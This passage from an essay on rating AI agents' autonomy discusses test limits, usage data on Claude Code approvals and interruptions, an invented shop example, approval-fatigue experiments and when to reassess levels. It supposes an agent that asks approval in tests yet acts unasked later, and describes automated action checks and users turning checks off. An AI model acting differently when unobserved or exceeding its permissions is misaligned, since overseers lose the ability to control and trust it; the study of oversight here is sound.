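It is difficult to prove that an agent operates no higher than its assigned level. An agent that asks for approval in all of 500 tests may still act without asking in the 501st. Pittman's untested proposal for grading unfamiliar machines by comparing their actions with a table of human actions has the same limit. It gives only a minimum level, because an observer can't infer the maximum from what a machine happens to do.

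Inspecting the code can help an assessor check an agent's autonomy level. If software outside the model blocks every payment until a person approves it, the assessor can check that block instead of relying on the agent to always ask for approval. A certificate would be most convincing if it based the agent's maximum level on enforced limits and used tests to show how the agent behaves within them.

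### Observing real use

Most of the public data on real use concern coding agents, which usually leave detailed logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn is the time the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

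Running time by itself is a poor measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, so its turns get shorter even if people supervise it no more closely. Anthropic also points out that running times rose smoothly, without jumping when new models appeared. This suggests that users' trust, the tasks they chose and changes to the product all contributed to the rise.

New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something went wrong. An assessor who counted only approvals would conclude that experienced users had largely stopped supervising.

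*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check on Anthropic's findings. It uses almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, so both sources show many short turns and a few very long ones. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but *SWE-chat* found that users interrupted more often, in 4.5% of turns compared with about 3% in which Claude Code asked. The two studies cover different users and periods, so neither result necessarily holds for Claude Code in general.

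Interruptions are also only a small part of the supervision in that dataset. Users corrected or rejected the agent's work, or reported a failure, after about 46% of their prompts. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) examined 7,581 code changes proposed by GitHub's agent and found no human intervention in 58% of them. Some of those changes may still have been supervised, because a person who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong may leave no trace.

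*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers begin supervising an agent before it starts, when they configure it and plan the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews that identified four forms of oversight, most of which a log of approvals does not record: setting limits beforehand, planning together, monitoring live and reviewing afterwards.

Transcripts can also show who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. This split resembles the 2000 proposal by Parasuraman and colleagues to give each function its own level. However, the study excludes unattended use, where people probably decide least.

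Asking users directly also has problems. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. They piloted the survey with Feng and colleagues' five user roles, but participants found the roles difficult and slow to interpret, so the final survey used a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for only 2.1%. Much of the rest remained unexplained. Two colleagues may use the same agent quite differently, which counts against giving it one level based on its average use.

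### One coding agent with two permission settings

In this invented example, a coding agent adds discount codes to an online shop. It works in a separate copy of the shop's software, and its changes reach customers only after someone approves the release. The job takes 60 minutes, including 6 minutes of a person's attention.

At first the agent asks before every action. It makes 40 requests, the last for the release, and the person spends nine seconds on each. The owner then changes only the permissions, keeping the same model and tools. The agent may now edit files and run commands in the copy without asking, and it lists everything it did at the end. The person must still approve the release, and does so after examining the finished change for six minutes, the same total time they spent on the 40 requests.

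| Basis for the rating | Asks before every action | Asks only before the release |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides (Sheridan–Verplank) | Level 5 for every action | Level 7 in the copy, level 5 for the release |
| Share of the person's time (ALFUS) | 10%, so levels 7 to 9 | 10%, so levels 7 to 9 |
| Conditions | Works only in the copy | Works only in the copy |
| Fallback if nobody answers | Stops at the next action; the shop stays as it was | Finishes, then waits; the shop stays as it was |
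| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | No clear level | Level 4, approver |

The first arrangement fits none of Feng and colleagues' levels, which don't cover agents that plan their own work but ask before every step. The second fits Level 4 well, since the agent contacts the person only about a consequential action.

Only the ratings for decisions and for the user's role reflect the new permissions. The ratings for conditions and fallback depend mainly on the separate copy, and they are reassuring only if that copy is truly separate. If a command could send customer records to an outside website, the harm would remain even if the shop itself were unchanged. Inspecting the code and the network settings could show whether the copy is separate, but the person could not determine this in 6 minutes.

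### Forty quick approvals or one careful review

The time scores are equal because they multiply the number of checks by their average length:

40 approvals × 9 seconds = 360 seconds = 1 review × 6 minutes

Forty approvals of nine seconds each and one six-minute review both take 10% of an hour, so they get the same score. The score doesn't measure what the person looked at or whether they could still prevent a mistake. With 40 approvals, the person could stop a harmful command before it ran, but nine seconds may not be enough to understand it. With one review, they can judge the whole change, but any harm from an earlier command has already happened. They also have to understand an hour's work that they didn't follow, which is a form of the out-of-the-loop problem.

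People seem to treat requests to approve an agent's actions differently from requests to approve its plans. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the action requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

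An experiment in the same article is stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval request per session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers whose own work was at risk. But the decline matters for the online shop, where the release is the last of 40 requests and the most important.

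An assessor can't infer how carefully developers examine an agent's actions from how carefully they review its code, or vice versa. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

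The time score can also change when the supervision doesn't. If a faster model did the same job in 15 minutes and still needed the same 6 minutes of a person's attention, the share would rise to 40% and the agent would drop from ALFUS levels 7–9 to levels 4–6. Anyone who reports a share of time should also give the number of checks, what each one covered and which actions the person could still stop.

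### When to reassess an agent, and who should do it

A level describes an agent in a particular arrangement, and several changes can make it wrong:

| What changes | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Model | How much help the agent needs, and whether it still asks at the right moments |
| Tools | What the agent can now affect, and whether anyone can undo it |
| Permissions | Who decides on each kind of action |
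| Surroundings | Whether the limits and the fallback still work |

Feng and colleagues would require a developer to renew an agent's certificate after the agent's technical specifications or surroundings change. Their example is a new tool that can alter a database, which creates more situations in which the agent should seek approval. Minor updates could go through a faster review.

If an organisation scores an agent's ability and permission separately, as Zheng and colleagues do, changing its permissions takes less work because only the permission score has to change. But when the organisation adds another agent, someone has to assess the new combination, even if every component already has a level.

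The permissions can change without any decision by the user. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described a default under which the agent asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). From 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans started in auto mode unless the customer had set another default. An automated check now approves or blocks each action, and the agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In the experiment with the paid testers, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so the new default may well be safer. But if a company had recorded "a person approves every action", its recorded level would have been out of date the next day, even though the model and tools were the same.

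The organisation that uses an agent should decide again what the agent may do, because it knows which systems the agent can reach and deals with the consequences of a mistake. It needs help from the developer, which has to announce changes to models and defaults before they take effect and should repeat the tests of how much help the agent needs. Users' habits also change, so the organisation should check its own logs from time to time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

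An outside assessor is most useful when people other than the developer and the organisation using the agent rely on the level, such as customers whose data the agent handles. Both the developer and the organisation may prefer a level that suits them, as the carmakers do in Koopman's Level 2 loophole. The assessor would need to see the permission settings in use as well as the product the developer submitted. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks switched off, at a time when the default setting still required approval.
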